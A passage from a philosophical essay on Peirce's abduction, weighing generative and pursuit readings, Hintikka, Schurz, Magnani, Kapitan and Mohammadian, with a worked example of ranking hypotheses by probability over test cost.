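These limits weaken the argument from numbers. Its example is a physicist in a laboratory, but the evolutionary argument gives the least support to insight in laboratory physics. Within thirty years of the 1898 lecture, physicists had developed relativity and quantum mechanics, where intuitions about ordinary bodies are often a hindrance. Either insight extends further than the evolutionary argument supports, or physicists have other ways of keeping their lists of hypotheses short. If they have other ways of doing this for atoms, they may also use them for ordinary objects such as stones and spears.

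Another worry is selective memory. Peirce gave no count of anybody's guesses. People remember the hypotheses that worked, and most failures never get into print, so "a dozen" may be a serious underestimate. This objection lowers the success rate Peirce claimed, but it doesn't make chance a serious alternative. Suppose a billion people each made a thousand random guesses a day for a century. With 10^24 possibilities, they would have about one chance in 27 million of hitting the true hypothesis even once. And if the physicist needs a thousand guesses instead of twelve, about 70 of the 80 bits of narrowing would still happen before the first guess.

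Whether the narrowing is inborn remains open. The physicist ignores the dowager empress partly because earlier inquirers found out what kinds of things affect instruments. Such results add up quickly when people can check them along the way. An inquirer can find one hypothesis among 10^24 by making twenty-four successive choices, each among ten options. If the inquirer can check each choice before making the next, the search takes at most 240 checks. Generations of inquirers who built on each other's results could in this way do much of what Peirce credited to instinct.

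Peirce could reply that the first inquirers had no earlier results, and that somebody had to hit on options worth checking. That is fair, but it supports only a modest starting endowment, something like the chicken's, rather than a faculty for guessing the laws of nature.

Around 1902 Peirce said he would let "instinct" cover habits that come from early training and tradition as well as inherited ones, because it is hard to tell them apart. On that definition physicists certainly have an instinct for good hypotheses, but evolution no longer explains it. Paavola objects more generally that "instinct" may be only a name for processes we do not understand, and that naming them is no evidence of a distinct faculty.

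Peirce did offer some direct evidence. While he was on a boat trip, someone stole his overcoat and a valuable Coast Survey watch. He had the waiters stand in a row on deck and chatted with each one, but noticed nothing. He told himself that he had to name somebody anyway, walked a small loop, and turned back certain which man it was. He turned out to be right. To explain this, he cited experiments he had done with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow in the 1880s, in which people detected changes of pressure on their fingertips more often than chance, even when they were not conscious of any change.

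In Paavola's reading of the story, Peirce had reasons for his guess but was not aware of them, which makes insight much less mysterious. But the waiters were already standing in a row, so Peirce had his list of candidates, and the people in the experiments did not have to think up an explanation at all. The story and the experiments are evidence that unnoticed clues help people choose among possibilities, but not that they help people invent one.

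### Inquiry as questioning

Even if insight is real, it does not give an inquirer a method for forming hypotheses deliberately. Peirce admitted that an inquirer "cannot give any exact reason for his best guesses". The only practical advice in the watch story is to stop straining, because Peirce believed that his effort to detect symptoms of guilt had prevented him from seeing them.

In *Socratic Epistemology*, Hintikka claims that a logic of discovery already exists. He distinguishes a game's definitory rules, which in chess specify the legal moves, from its strategic rules, which help a player win. Logic textbooks contain only definitory rules. These specify which conclusions one may draw from a set of premises without making a mistake, but they don't help in deciding which conclusion is worth drawing. Hintikka's distinction weakens an argument philosophers used to make, that discovery has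 no logic because no rules can be given for it. Nobody denies that chess has strategy just because no rule guarantees a win.

In his model, an inquirer alternates between drawing deductions and putting questions to some source of information, such as a witness or an experiment. His argument for treating all inquiry this way assumes that we can evaluate each step rationally. To evaluate a step that brings in new information, we have to know where the information came from, what other answers that source might have given and how probable each was, and which other sources were available. But if we know all that, we may as well treat the information as the answer to a question. He thinks questions play much the same role in his model as abduction did for Peirce.

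The strategic rules concern which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. When every answer is sure to be true, choosing the best question is essentially the same as choosing the best premise for an inference. When answers may be false, the inquirer can "bracket" a doubtful one, setting it aside together with everything that depends on it, and reinstate it if later answers support it. Hintikka also insists that we can judge only whole strategies, not single moves. A risky line of thought that reaches the truth early may open up new ways of justifying it.

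At the port, Peirce could have asked a passer-by, "Is that the governor?", but only if he had already thought of the governor. He could also have asked, "For whom do people here carry canopies?", and the answer might have named an official he had never heard of. This is an advance on the 1903 schema, because an open question can add an entry to the candidate list. However, the new idea comes from an informant who knows the local customs, and Peirce would have to assume that the canopy has to do with rank rather than the sun.

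When an experimenter asks how one quantity depends on another, the result is something like a curve on graph paper. Hintikka points out that the experimenter does not have a full answer until they know which mathematical function the curve represents, and that this knowledge is mathematical, not empirical. Someone who does not know the function can have a perfect curve and still lack the hypothesis. So in the cases closest to Peirce's physicist, an experimenter who asks good questions must still invent part of the hypothesis.

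Jaakko and Merrill Hintikka's first version of the model, from the 1980s, was a game between an inquirer and nature that accounted for the inquirer's limited memory and attention. *Strategies of inquiry* (Genot 2018) argues that the later model gave up both the game theory and the naturalistic approach, and that the naturalistic approach better supports the claim that the model is a logic of discovery. That is plausible, since the best next question depends on what a real inquirer can notice and remember.

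*Abduction as a logic and methodology of discovery* (2004) uses the idea of strategy to answer two standard charges, that abduction is too weak to be useful and that it presupposes the hypothesis it is supposed to discover. The reply is that a strategy takes many inferences into account at once. Suppose that, besides the canopy, Peirce had seen people bowing to the rider and had watched him come out of the governor's residence. A hypothesis would then have to fit all three observations. This answers the charge of weakness well, because a visiting merchant who fits one clue will probably not fit them all. It only partly answers the charge of presupposing the hypothesis, because the residence might well make someone think of the governor for the first time, but only if they know whose residence it is.

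### Patterns for building a hypothesis

Redmond and Lopez-Orellana (2023), in *A Dynamic View of Hypotheses Generation in Abduction*, argue that an inquirer has to build the whole conditional, not just its "if" part. In their example, someone wakes on a clear, sunny morning and finds the car wet. The explanation is that today is Wednesday, and on Wednesdays a watering truck passes at five in the morning. The achievement is to think of the truck, since anybody can find out that it is Wednesday. They therefore call the conditional the hypothesis and "today is Wednesday" a mere assumption, and they note that one can confirm the day and still be wrong about what wet the car. Peirce used "hypothesis" differently in 1903, when he wrote that we have reason to suspect A, the "if" part. But their usage does separate cases in which the inquirer knows the rule from those in which the inquirer lacks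 it.

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, classified abductions partly in this way in 2008. He regards each pattern of abduction as a search strategy, because the structure of the problem narrows what kind of hypothesis to look for. He counts the patterns as forms of inference to the best explanation, so he does not support the generative reading, but its supporters can still use them.

| Pattern | What the inquirer already has | What the inquirer adds | Example |
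|---|---|---|---|
| Factual abduction | A surprising fact and a known rule | A particular fact | Governors ride under canopies, so perhaps this rider is the governor |
| Law abduction | A regularity and a more general law | A further law that connects them | Things with sugar in them taste sweet and pineapples taste sweet, so perhaps pineapples contain sugar |
| Theoretical-model abduction | A phenomenon and a whole theory | A model of the phenomenon within the theory | Newton's mechanics, applied to the tides, yields a model in which the moon pulls on the sea |
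| Common-cause abduction | Several properties that occur together | An unobserved cause they share | Metals have some inner structure that accounts for their typical properties |

Metals illustrate the last pattern. An inquirer notices that certain substances shine, conduct heat and electricity, and bend without breaking, and that a substance with one of these properties usually has the others. The inquirer looks for signs that one property produces the rest, for instance that shining makes a thing bend, and finds none. The inquirer then supposes that all these substances share some internal feature that produces every property on the list. One can test this supposition by checking whether a new substance that shines and conducts heat and electricity also bends, as it should. Physicists later identified the feature as electrons that move freely through the material.

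Schurz distinguishes such hypotheses from idle speculation by requiring causal unification, meaning that one supposed cause must account for several phenomena. In the old joke, opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This explanation fails the test because it invents one power for one effect, and nothing else follows from it.

Common-cause abduction requires that somebody has already picked out the properties and noticed that they go together, and that the inquirer assumes such a pattern has a cause. It produces a new idea, that of a feature nobody has observed and for which there may not yet be a word, but it does not reveal what the feature is. For example, the inquirer who first reasoned this way about metals would not have known about electrons.

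### Selective and creative abduction

Lorenzo Magnani, a philosopher who studies scientific reasoning, makes a simpler distinction between selective and creative abduction. In selective abduction, people choose from hypotheses they already have, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. In creative abduction, they come up with a new hypothesis. He also describes manipulative abduction, in which people learn by handling things before they have a theory of them. For example, an experimenter who keeps adjusting an apparatus may have a new experience before finding the words for it.

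This selection happens earlier than the one in the pursuit reading, although the word "selective" can make the two sound alike. Suppose a doctor knows a thousand diseases and, on seeing a patient, thinks of four. Narrowing the thousand to four takes about 8 bits of selection and produces a candidate list. Deciding which of the four to test for first takes another 2 bits, and only this decision is abduction on the pursuit reading.

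Peirce's inference at the port was also selective, since he knew about governors before he landed. If only creative abduction counted as forming a hypothesis, his most famous example would not be an abduction on the generative reading. It is more sensible to count selective abduction as well, because Peirce already had the idea of a governor but had not yet used it to explain this canopy.

Magnani thinks that conjecturing and evaluating cannot be separated, because we conjecture only the hypotheses that are likely to "check out", not every one that would fit the data, and so we have already done some evaluating. Yu and Zenker answer that one can conjecture a hypothesis without evaluating it, but cannot evaluate it without conjecturing it. For example, two friends who had fallen out are seen jogging together, and someone suggests as an explanation that a flower smells nice. Someone had to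 suggest this explanation before anyone could see that it was hopeless.

The answer works for hypotheses that people put forward, but Magnani's point concerns those that never come to mind, and in real life nobody thinks of the flower. Yu and Zenker say that a hypothesis in Peirce's sense has to be plausible as well as possible. A rain of gasoline would explain a wet road, but it is not plausible enough to qualify. This makes plausibility a condition for forming a hypothesis, which concedes much of what Magnani wanted.

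A doctor cannot diagnose a disease that nobody has described by selecting from known diseases. In 1981 American doctors began to report a rare pneumonia and a rare cancer among previously healthy young men. Both illnesses were already in the textbooks, and a doctor could have diagnosed each separately. Because they kept turning up in the same group of people, and sometimes in the same patient, doctors inferred an underlying failure of the immune system and described a new disease, AIDS, before anyone had isolated the virus. This inference has the form of a common-cause abduction, and it left the cause as unspecified as in the case of metals, so that some researchers at first suspected a recreational drug.

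## How hypotheses are ranked for testing on the pursuit reading

On the pursuit reading, abduction is the reasoning people use to decide which of their hypotheses to test next, regardless of how they came up with them. For example, when some researchers suspected that a recreational drug caused AIDS and others suspected an infection, they had several hypotheses and too little money and staff to test them all at once.

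McKaughan, the main defender of this reading, wrote that abduction makes "comparative recommendations about which available hypotheses are to be tested", in a passage that Mohammadian quotes. Recommending a hypothesis here means saying that it deserves a test, not that it is true or even more likely than its rivals. McKaughan thinks the generative reading gets important features of Peirce's view wrong, but he claims only that the pursuit reading must "at the very least" be part of any account of Peirce's remarks on abduction.

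### McKaughan's case

Several passages in Peirce make little sense if abduction ranks hypotheses by their truth. In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup (2017) endorses McKaughan's reading of them. Around 1896 Peirce wrote that the best hypothesis is the one most readily refuted if it is false, and that this "far outweighs the trifling merit of being likely" (1.120). In 1901 he wrote that a hypothesis's improbability is sometimes itself a reason to test it (6.533). In 1902 he described abduction as a reason for giving a theory "a high place in the list of theories" that call for further examination (2.776).

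McKaughan, like Burks and Tomis Kapitan, also argues from what Peirce meant by inference. Peirce held that reasoning is deliberate and self-controlled. He said that calling an uncontrollable operation of thought logically sound or unsound is as ridiculous as calling the growth of your hair morally good or bad. Nobody controls which ideas occur to them, so it seems that having an idea cannot be an inference. Ranking hypotheses can be an inference, because people can give reasons for an order of testing and change it when someone criticizes those reasons. This is a good argument that abduction includes ranking, but it excludes the forming of hypotheses from abduction only if every part of an inference has to be under the reasoner's control.

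Larry Laudan and Peter Achinstein share McKaughan's interest in pursuit, but they disagree with Peirce, and with each other, about what makes a theory worth pursuing. In 1977 Laudan advised scientists to pursue whichever research tradition (a family of theories with shared assumptions and methods) was solving problems fastest. Nyrup, following Whitt, objects that a tradition's record matters only as evidence of its future performance, and that a new tradition may have good prospects but no record.

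In 1993, Achinstein took Peirce to hold that a theory is reasonable to pursue if it would explain some phenomena, meets general standards such as simplicity, and would not take too many resources to investigate. He thought this far too permissive, and his example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. Bohr wanted to explain the light that atoms emit in terms of their structure, so not just any explanation would do. Whether a theory deserves work therefore depends on the questions a scientist has good reason to ask. Peirce could accept this, since he thought inquirers should also consider how valuable an answer would be.

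### Critic and methodeutic

Peirce treated the choice of which hypotheses to test first as a matter for methodeutic, the branch of his logic that deals with whether an argument is advantageous. He distinguished it from critic, which deals with whether an argument is admissible. In 1902 he applied to the Carnegie Institution for money to write up his logic, and the memoirs he outlined included *On the Justification of Abduction* and *Of Methodeutic*.

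"Any hypothesis which explains the facts is justified critically," Peirce wrote in a draft, and he added that we still have to select among the justifiable ones. The governor, visiting prince and winner-of-a-bet hypotheses are therefore all critically justified, and this is not a defect in critic. The complaint that the 1903 schema lets in too many hypotheses looks less serious if Peirce expected the selection to happen in methodeutic.

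Peirce thought abductions were the only arguments that need this second examination. Someone who draws two valid conclusions from the same true premises can keep both without further work. But two explanations of the same canopy are usually rivals, and finding out which is right takes time.

Peirce does not always keep the two examinations separate. In the 1902 draft, suitability for testing is a reason to choose one admissible hypothesis over another. A year later, in *Pragmatism*, he made testability a condition of being admissible at all. The texts are consistent if an untestable hypothesis is not really a hypothesis. Peirce said nearly this in another Carnegie draft, where he called the supposition that all blue things turn bright scarlet in complete darkness "simply meaningless". Critic would then exclude hypotheses that nobody could ever test, and methodeutic would compare how easily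 the rest can be tested.

Peirce used the card game whist to explain why an inquirer may act on a hypothesis without evidence that it is true. Three rounds remain, and the player who leads does not know who holds which cards. If the cards are distributed in one particular way, he can win the trick he needs by leading a particular card. If they are not, no lead will win it. He should therefore play as if they are distributed that way. He loses nothing by assuming this, so he does not need an opinion on how probable it is.

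Scientists are rarely in this position, since they usually have several hypotheses that might succeed, but Peirce's description of how they should treat the chosen one is still helpful. As a member of a scientific community that can wait five centuries for an answer, a scientist should stay uncommitted. But the scientist also has to act the next morning, and a half-hearted experimenter will not do the experiment properly. Peirce's model was Dmitri Mendeleev, who committed himself to detailed predictions of three undiscovered elements (gallium, scandium and germanium) based on a very rough arrangement of the known ones. Peirce even called this attitude "belief", but he meant belief for the purposes of conduct, which here meant looking for the most surprising consequence of the hypothesis and testing it.

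The Carnegie application supports McKaughan only in part. Peirce wrote that *after* abductions "have been admitted to be just", one must still ask whether they are advantageous. In that sentence, the abductions are complete before anyone ranks them. Paavola (2004), in *Abduction through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic*, similarly notes that on this wording methodeutic starts once somebody has generated the hypotheses. A pursuit reader can answer by citing a different draft, in which Peirce wrote that methodeutic primarily "concerns abduction alone" and that economic considerations should govern "the conduct of abduction". The drafts show beyond doubt that Peirce thought abduction calls for ranking, but they leave open whether the ranking is itself the abduction.

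### The economy of research

In the 1870s, Peirce asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of money, time and energy. By 1901 he was applying this question to hypotheses. In a passage from that year, reprinted in 2013 as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, he remarked that disproving a single hypothesis may take several able people their whole working lives.

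Peirce had a more philosophical reason for making economy the standard. Paavola quotes a 1902 text in which Peirce says that an abduction "cannot be absolutely bad", because sincere inquirers will eventually reach any truth they can reach, however badly they start. One abduction can therefore be better than another only by leading to the truth at less expense. In the Carnegie drafts he concluded that discovery only speeds up an event that would have happened sooner or later. This reasoning depends on great optimism about inquiry in the very long run. A single researcher who tests hypotheses in a bad enough order may never find the right one.

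In the 1901 manuscript on choosing hypotheses, Peirce divided the economic considerations into three groups (7.220).

- **Cost.** A hypothesis that people can test cheaply should go early, even if it is barely admissible otherwise, because disposing of it clears the ground. Peirce's example was the decipherment of cuneiform, where scholars gained a good deal by quickly refuting one or two hypotheses that nobody had thought likely.
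- **The value of the hypothesis in itself.** Here Peirce put whatever leads us to expect that the hypothesis may be true, including both instinct and evidence.
- **Its bearing on other projects.** Most hypotheses fail, so an inquirer should consider what would be left after a failure. A billiard player likewise thinks about where the balls will stop.

The last group contains Peirce's least obvious advice. If one suspects that a quantity *y* depends on *x* as *y = a + bx²*, he suggested trying *y = cx* first, even though one expects it to be false, because the differences between its predictions and the data would be easier to interpret. He also recommended breaking a hypothesis into small parts and testing one at a time, as in the game of twenty questions, where good players can identify one object among about a million. Broad hypotheses also have an advantage, because testing one may settle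 several inquiries together.

Likelihood appears on Peirce's list, but he distrusted it. He called likelihoods "treacherous guides" and thought that nothing had wasted so much time in research as inquirers' attachment to them. His criticism covers only some judgments of probability. As Nyrup explains, Peirce usually kept "probability" for judgments with an empirical basis and used "likelihood" for how well a hypothesis agrees with our preconceptions. A doctor who knows how often a symptom indicates each of four diseases has probabilities in this sense, while one who merely finds a diagnosis natural has a likelihood, which Peirce would nearly always disregard.

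Even a hypothesis's real probability affects its ranking only indirectly. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce said that if a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, he would reply, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold." The claim's improbability matters because testing it would almost certainly waste time. Peirce added that economy would override every other serious consideration in abduction, if there were any others. Bellucci and Pietarinen (2021) give economy a smaller role. They treat it as one of three maxims and say it guides the choice of a hypothesis even where the other two, pragmatism and simplicity, no longer apply. The difference is partly verbal, since Peirce often defended simplicity on economic grounds.

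### A worked example

Suppose a damp patch appears on an apartment wall, and the owner thinks of three possible causes: a leaking pipe, a blocked gutter, or an overflow from the neighbor's bath. Checking the pipe requires opening the wall, checking the gutter requires climbing a ladder, and checking the bath only requires asking the neighbor. Assume that exactly one of these is the cause, that each test is decisive, and that the owner keeps testing until a test confirms one of them.

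| Hypothesis | Probability | Cost of the test | Probability divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking pipe | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Blocked gutter | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Overflowing bath | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

An owner who starts with the most probable cause opens the wall first. The total cost is 10 if the pipe is leaking, 12 if it is the gutter and 13 if it is the bath, so the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 13 = 11.2. Ranking by probability divided by cost reverses the order, so the owner tests the least probable hypothesis first. The average is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 13 = 7.6, about a third less.

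No other order does better. Suppose two adjacent hypotheses have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and costs c₁ and c₂. Swapping them does not affect the others. If the owner tests hypothesis 1 first, the money is wasted whenever hypothesis 2 is true, so the average waste is p₂ × c₁. In the opposite order it is p₁ × c₂. Hypothesis 1 should therefore come first whenever p₁/c₁ is greater than p₂/c₂.

Peirce did not state this rule, but it agrees with his advice. In the Lowell lecture he said to try a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that might take a month, even if the quick one seems "a good deal less" likely. With three days against thirty, the rule gives the same order as long as the quick hypothesis is more than a tenth as probable as the slow one. The rule also helps explain why he could ignore likelihoods. The owner of the apartment could badly misjudge how likely the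 pipe and bath hypotheses are, and asking the neighbor before opening the wall would still be right. When the tests take similar amounts of time, money and effort, however, the order depends almost entirely on the probabilities, and an inquirer who ignores them has little basis for choosing.

The owner has learned nothing about the wall by ranking the hypotheses. The bath is ranked first, but its probability is still only 0.2. Mohammadian says that for Peirce, in general, a higher rank does not bring an explanation closer to the truth. Even facts that make a hypothesis objectively probable only "recommend it for inductive testing", in Peirce's words.

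The rule has limits when money is short. Suppose the owner has only 12 to spend. Asking the neighbor and checking the gutter costs 3, which leaves too little to open the wall and test the pipe, so the owner has a 0.5 chance of confirming the cause. Skipping the neighbor and testing the gutter and the pipe costs 12 and raises the chance to 0.8. Nyrup finds that measuring a hypothesis by its expected value per unit of cost has awkward consequences. He suggests it may be better to treat the budget as fixed and choose the most valuable set of hypotheses that fits within it.

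A more serious limit is that the candidate list may be incomplete. If the damp comes from something the owner has not thought of, such as condensation behind a bookcase, every order costs 13 and finds nothing. If there is an even chance of this, the three listed probabilities are halved, the averages rise to 12.1 and 10.3, and the better order saves only 1.8 instead of 3.6. An owner who is sure that the list is complete will ask the neighbor, check the gutter, and, if neither is the source, blame the pipe without opening the wall. This lowers the average cost to 2.6 if the list is complete, but if the real cause is missing from it, the owner spends 3 and ends up wrongly blaming the pipe.

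Mohammadian illustrates the pursuit reading with a case from radio astronomy that shows the same limit. In 1964 and 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson kept detecting unexplained noise in their antenna, even when they aimed it at parts of the sky that should have had no source. They could test whether the noise came from New York City just by turning the antenna. Testing whether it came from the pigeons nesting inside meant evicting the birds and cleaning up after them, and ruling out fallout from a nuclear test meant waiting to see whether the noise faded. Testing New York first was sensible, but the noise came from none of these sources. Although ranking helped them rule out wrong hypotheses with little effort, it could not have supplied the right one, which was that the noise was radiation left over from the Big Bang. They learned of that possibility from a casual conversation about the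 work of Robert Dicke's group.

### Mohammadian's objections

Mohammadian defends the two-phase reading, so he accepts that abduction includes ranking, but he denies that it consists only of ranking. One of his arguments is that anyone of normal intelligence could learn to rank hypotheses by rules, whereas Peirce thought that only people such as Galileo, Kepler, Faraday and Maxwell could make the abductions that lead to laws of nature. Peirce excluded even Albert Michelson, a leading physicist who later won a Nobel Prize.

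But following rules well can take exceptional talent, as Hintikka's comparison with chess suggests. The economy of research is not mechanical either. In the Carnegie application Peirce called its laws "mere general tendencies to which exceptions are frequent", and a scientist may need unusual judgment to see which hypothesis would teach the most if it failed. Guessing that a man under a canopy is the governor takes no genius, so genius cannot be a mark of abduction on any reading. Mohammadian is probably still right about what Peirce admired in Kepler and the others, because in the 1901 manuscript Peirce wrote of hypotheses "made by clear genius", which describes making hypotheses rather than ranking them.

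Mohammadian also points out that Peirce discusses invention and economy together. In the footnote where he says that abduction "originates every proposition", Peirce adds that the true hypothesis will be suggested at last, however carelessly people perform the abduction, and that a correct logic helps by making this happen "at small expenditure of every kind". A pursuit reader can reply that, whatever else happens in abduction, logic can improve only its economy. This is a reasonable reading of the footnote, but it gives up the claim that abduction is nothing more than ranking. It also doesn't quite fit the wording, because Peirce wanted to reduce the expenditure involved in getting the true hypothesis suggested, and that happens before anyone can rank it.

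The objection Mohammadian considers fatal is that the pursuit reading leaves no place in science for insight, which Peirce called "the sheet-anchor of science". Peirce never discussed insight in connection with deduction or induction, so Mohammadian argues that it would have no role if abduction only ranked hypotheses. The pursuit reading would also leave Peirce without his explanation of why science has limits, since rules for ranking hypotheses don't explain why our guesses fail for atoms.

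In the paragraph that contains the "sheet-anchor" remark, Peirce discusses what gives a hypothesis value in itself, and as Paavola notes, he counts instinctive considerations as well as reasoned ones. Other things being equal, inquirers should test a hypothesis earlier if it seems natural and sensible. Insight therefore helps rank hypotheses. If it becomes less reliable for atoms, inquirers lose one of their guides to what is worth testing and waste more experiments. The pursuit reading can therefore explain why progress becomes harder in such areas, though perhaps not why Peirce thought an entire method was nearly exhausted.

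A pursuit reader can also deny that everything science needs must belong to one of the three inferences. Science depends on people noticing surprising facts, and nobody calls that abduction. Forming hypotheses could likewise be a necessary step that comes before the inference starts. Mohammadian's objection therefore does not refute the pursuit reading, but a pursuit reader who adopts this defense has to look outside the theory of abduction to explain how the physicist gets from trillions of trillions of hypotheses to a dozen.

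## Whether forming and ranking belong to one inference

Peirce insisted that abduction is an inference and that it originates ideas. These claims seem hard to reconcile, because he thought hypotheses come from insight, an instinct for guessing, but also held that all reasoning is deliberate and self-controlled. If abduction is guessing, it does not seem to be an inference. If it is the controlled ranking of guesses, it may well be an inference, but it does not seem to originate ideas.

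Peirce made the problem harder by being strict about what counts as reasoning. Around 1902, in a passage Paavola quotes, he wrote that even if a mental operation were just like reasoning in every other way, being unconscious would "deprive it of the title of reasoning". In 1895 he gave the example of a stranger who seems dishonest because of signs too slight to identify. The impression may be well founded, but Peirce said such results, "though inferential in their nature", are "not exactly inferences".

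In 1901 Peirce admitted that a novice in logic might be surprised to hear him call a guess an inference. He said one could as easily define inference to exclude abduction as to include it, and that he included it because there was no other good class to put it in. The dilemma is about more than classification, however, because Peirce also thought abduction had its own kind of validity, which it could not get from being labeled an inference.

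Some readers avoid the dilemma by keeping instinct out of logic. Burks suggested that Peirce's talk of instinct refers to people's untaught habits of reasoning, which a logician can develop into a theory. Fann thought Peirce was discussing psychology in those passages. Paavola answers that the late Peirce did not separate logic from psychology so neatly. In 1911, for example, Peirce wrote that the reason for accepting an abductive conclusion is that people must trust their power of getting at the truth, since it is their only guide.

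### Kapitan's decomposition

Tomis Kapitan, who wrote a series of articles on abduction in the 1990s, concluded that Peirce's claims about it could not all be true. Shaffer (2022), in *Integrating Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation*, lists four claims that Kapitan found in Peirce:

- Abduction is an inference or includes one.
- Its purpose is both to generate new hypotheses and to select some for further examination.
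- It includes every operation that produces theories.
- Its reasoning cannot be reduced to deduction or induction.

Mohammadian counts Kapitan as a pursuit reader, but this list classifies him as taking Peirce's abduction to include both forming and ranking hypotheses. Kapitan rejected the claim that abduction is a third kind of reasoning.

The Commens Encyclopedia (2000) summarizes Kapitan's argument. Like McKaughan, he held that inference is controlled, so the arrival of an idea, such as the damp apartment owner's thought of the neighbor's bath, is not an inference. He considered the choice of what to test a practical inference, meaning one that ends in a recommendation to act. The owner might reason, "I want to know what caused the damp. Anyone who wants to know this should start with the hypothesis that is most economical to test. That is the bath, so I should start with the bath." This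 inference is deductively valid because the conclusion must be true if the premises are, even if the bath never overflowed. Some of the premises, such as how often baths overflow, come from induction, so on this argument there is no third kind of inference.

Kapitan reached this view after trying to repair the 1903 schema. He kept its two premises and added a third, that the hypothesis H is more economical than its envisioned competitors. He then tried four conclusions.

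| What the reasoner concludes | Why Kapitan was not satisfied |
|---|---|
| There is reason to suspect that H is true | Peirce denied that an abduction makes its conclusion probable or worthy of belief |
| H is more plausible than its competitors | The argument is deductively valid, so it is not a third kind of inference |
| H is more plausible, and so, on probation, H | Accepting H on probation is only accepting it as plausible, so this adds nothing |
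| H is more plausible, and so anyone who wants an explanation should examine H further | This is a practical inference, and it leaves out how anyone thought of H |

In the damp wall example, asking the neighbor is easy, but that is no reason to suspect the bath. The first conclusion, that the hypothesis is more plausible, therefore follows only if "plausible" means something like "worth examining". In 1910, Peirce instead defined plausibility as the degree to which a theory should recommend itself to our belief when the only evidence is that instinct favors it. In that sense, the pipe could be the most plausible hypothesis and the bath the most economical, and the argument would fail. Under either meaning, the added premise does not produce a good argument of a new kind.

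One might object that Kapitan gets a deduction only by adding the rule for selecting hypotheses as a premise. An induction about a bag of beans also becomes a deduction if we add the premise that the sample resembles the rest of the bag. Kapitan has a reasonable answer. Someone who infers that all the beans are white makes a claim about beans nobody has examined, and a black bean would refute it. The owner's conclusion is only about what to do, so a dry bath would not refute it.

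This answer depends on treating the recommendation as the conclusion. Bellucci and Pietarinen instead treat the hypothesis itself as the conclusion, put forward, as in Peirce's 1905 wording, only as something to inquire into. On their view, the owner moves non-deductively from the damp to the bath and commits to it only very weakly. This is close to accepting H on probation, a version Kapitan seems to dismiss too quickly. Mendeleev not only found his periodic arrangement plausible but also worked out detailed predictions from it. Shaffer, drawing on the philosopher L. J. Cohen, distinguishes belief from a voluntary kind of acceptance in which someone tries out a proposition and some of its implications. That kind of acceptance better describes what a tester does.

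Shaffer also tries to defend the irreducibility claim by dividing abduction into two forms. In what he calls modal abduction, the reasoner concludes that a hypothesis is possible given everything already known, and repeats this for each hypothesis to build a set. In practical abduction, the reasoner recommends examining the members of the set that are useful enough to pursue. This allows hypotheses to be compared, which the 1903 schema does not. But each hypothesis already appears in a premise of its modal abduction, so Frankfurt's objection applies again. Shaffer says that neither form is deduction or induction, but Kapitan's argument about practical inference applies unchanged to practical abduction.

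### The involuntary step in every inference

Mohammadian agrees with Kapitan that forming a hypothesis is not an inference by itself, but argues that it can still be one phase of an inference, because every inference has a part that nobody controls. He relies on Peirce's 1893 analysis, which divides inference into colligation, observation and judgment. Colligation means bringing the premises together to consider them as a whole.

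| Step | In a deduction about the beans | In an abduction at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Colligation | Put together "every bean in the bag is white" and "this handful came from the bag" | Put together the canopy, the four horsemen and the man riding under it |
| Observation | See that if both are true, the handful must be white | The idea of the governor comes to mind |
| Judgment | Accept that the handful is white | Admit the governor as a hypothesis |

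People choose which premises to bring together and whether to accept the conclusion, but they cannot choose what they observe. Someone who understands the two statements about the beans cannot help seeing what follows, and Peirce wrote that this involves "a peculiar sense of constraint". In an 1898 lecture he described abduction similarly, as beginning with the colligation of separately observed facts, followed by an observation in which we make "a surrender to the Insistence of an Idea". If deduction is an inference despite its involuntary step, such a step cannot disqualify abduction.

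This is a good answer to the argument that forming hypotheses cannot belong to an inference because nobody controls it. It also helps explain Peirce's 1903 remark that self-control "originates nothing". The idea originates in the observation, and the reasoner exercises self-control before and after it.

Mohammadian cites Kapitan for the point that observation is involuntary. The two therefore agree about what a reasoner controls, but disagree about whether the arrival of a hypothesis is an observation within the inference or an event before it.

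The three steps also do not include ranking. They describe how a single hypothesis arrives, but the apartment owner had three hypotheses. Either the owner made three abductions and then ranked the results, or made one abduction with three observations and a single judgment at the end. Mohammadian puts ranking inside abduction, so he needs something like the second account. But in the 1898 lecture Peirce said that we must admit the idea "at any rate for the time being", which sounds as if we admit each hypothesis when it occurs to us, before comparing it with others.

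### Seeing what follows and thinking of something new

The comparison is only as good as the resemblance between seeing that a conclusion follows and having a new idea, and in the bean example the two are not much alike. Everyone who understands the premises about the beans should see the same conclusion, but at the port one traveler may think of the governor and another of a visiting prince without either making a mistake. The premises constrain the deduction, while much of the constraint on the abduction comes from what the traveler already knows about Turkish provinces.

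The comparison looks better with harder deductions. One can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles by drawing a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. The theorem does not mention this line, so somebody had to think of it. In 1885, in a passage Paavola quotes, Peirce wrote that all deduction involves constructing a diagram, experimenting on it in the imagination, and observing "unnoticed and hidden relations among the parts". So a deduction can also depend on an idea that some people have and others do not, and geometry is still considered reasoning.

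But the proof counts as an inference because anyone can check it once the line is there, regardless of how the geometer came to think of the line. Peirce's own standard, from around 1902, was similar. He said a reasoner need not be aware of the whole mental process, but must compare the premises with the conclusion and observe how they are related. A traveler who has thought of the governor can meet this standard by checking that a governor would account for the canopy. This check justifies treating the governor as a hypothesis, and would justify it equally well if a fellow passenger had suggested him.

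The comparison therefore shows that an abduction may contain an involuntary step, but not that having the idea is reasoning. Kapitan can still say that the inference starts only once the idea is there. The 1908 essay that Mohammadian cites as further evidence gives Kapitan some support. Peirce wrote there that we cannot help accepting a conjecture at the value we give it, but he added that this plea is not a justification, only "a confession of having failed to train ourselves to control our thoughts".

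### Separating the instinct from the inference

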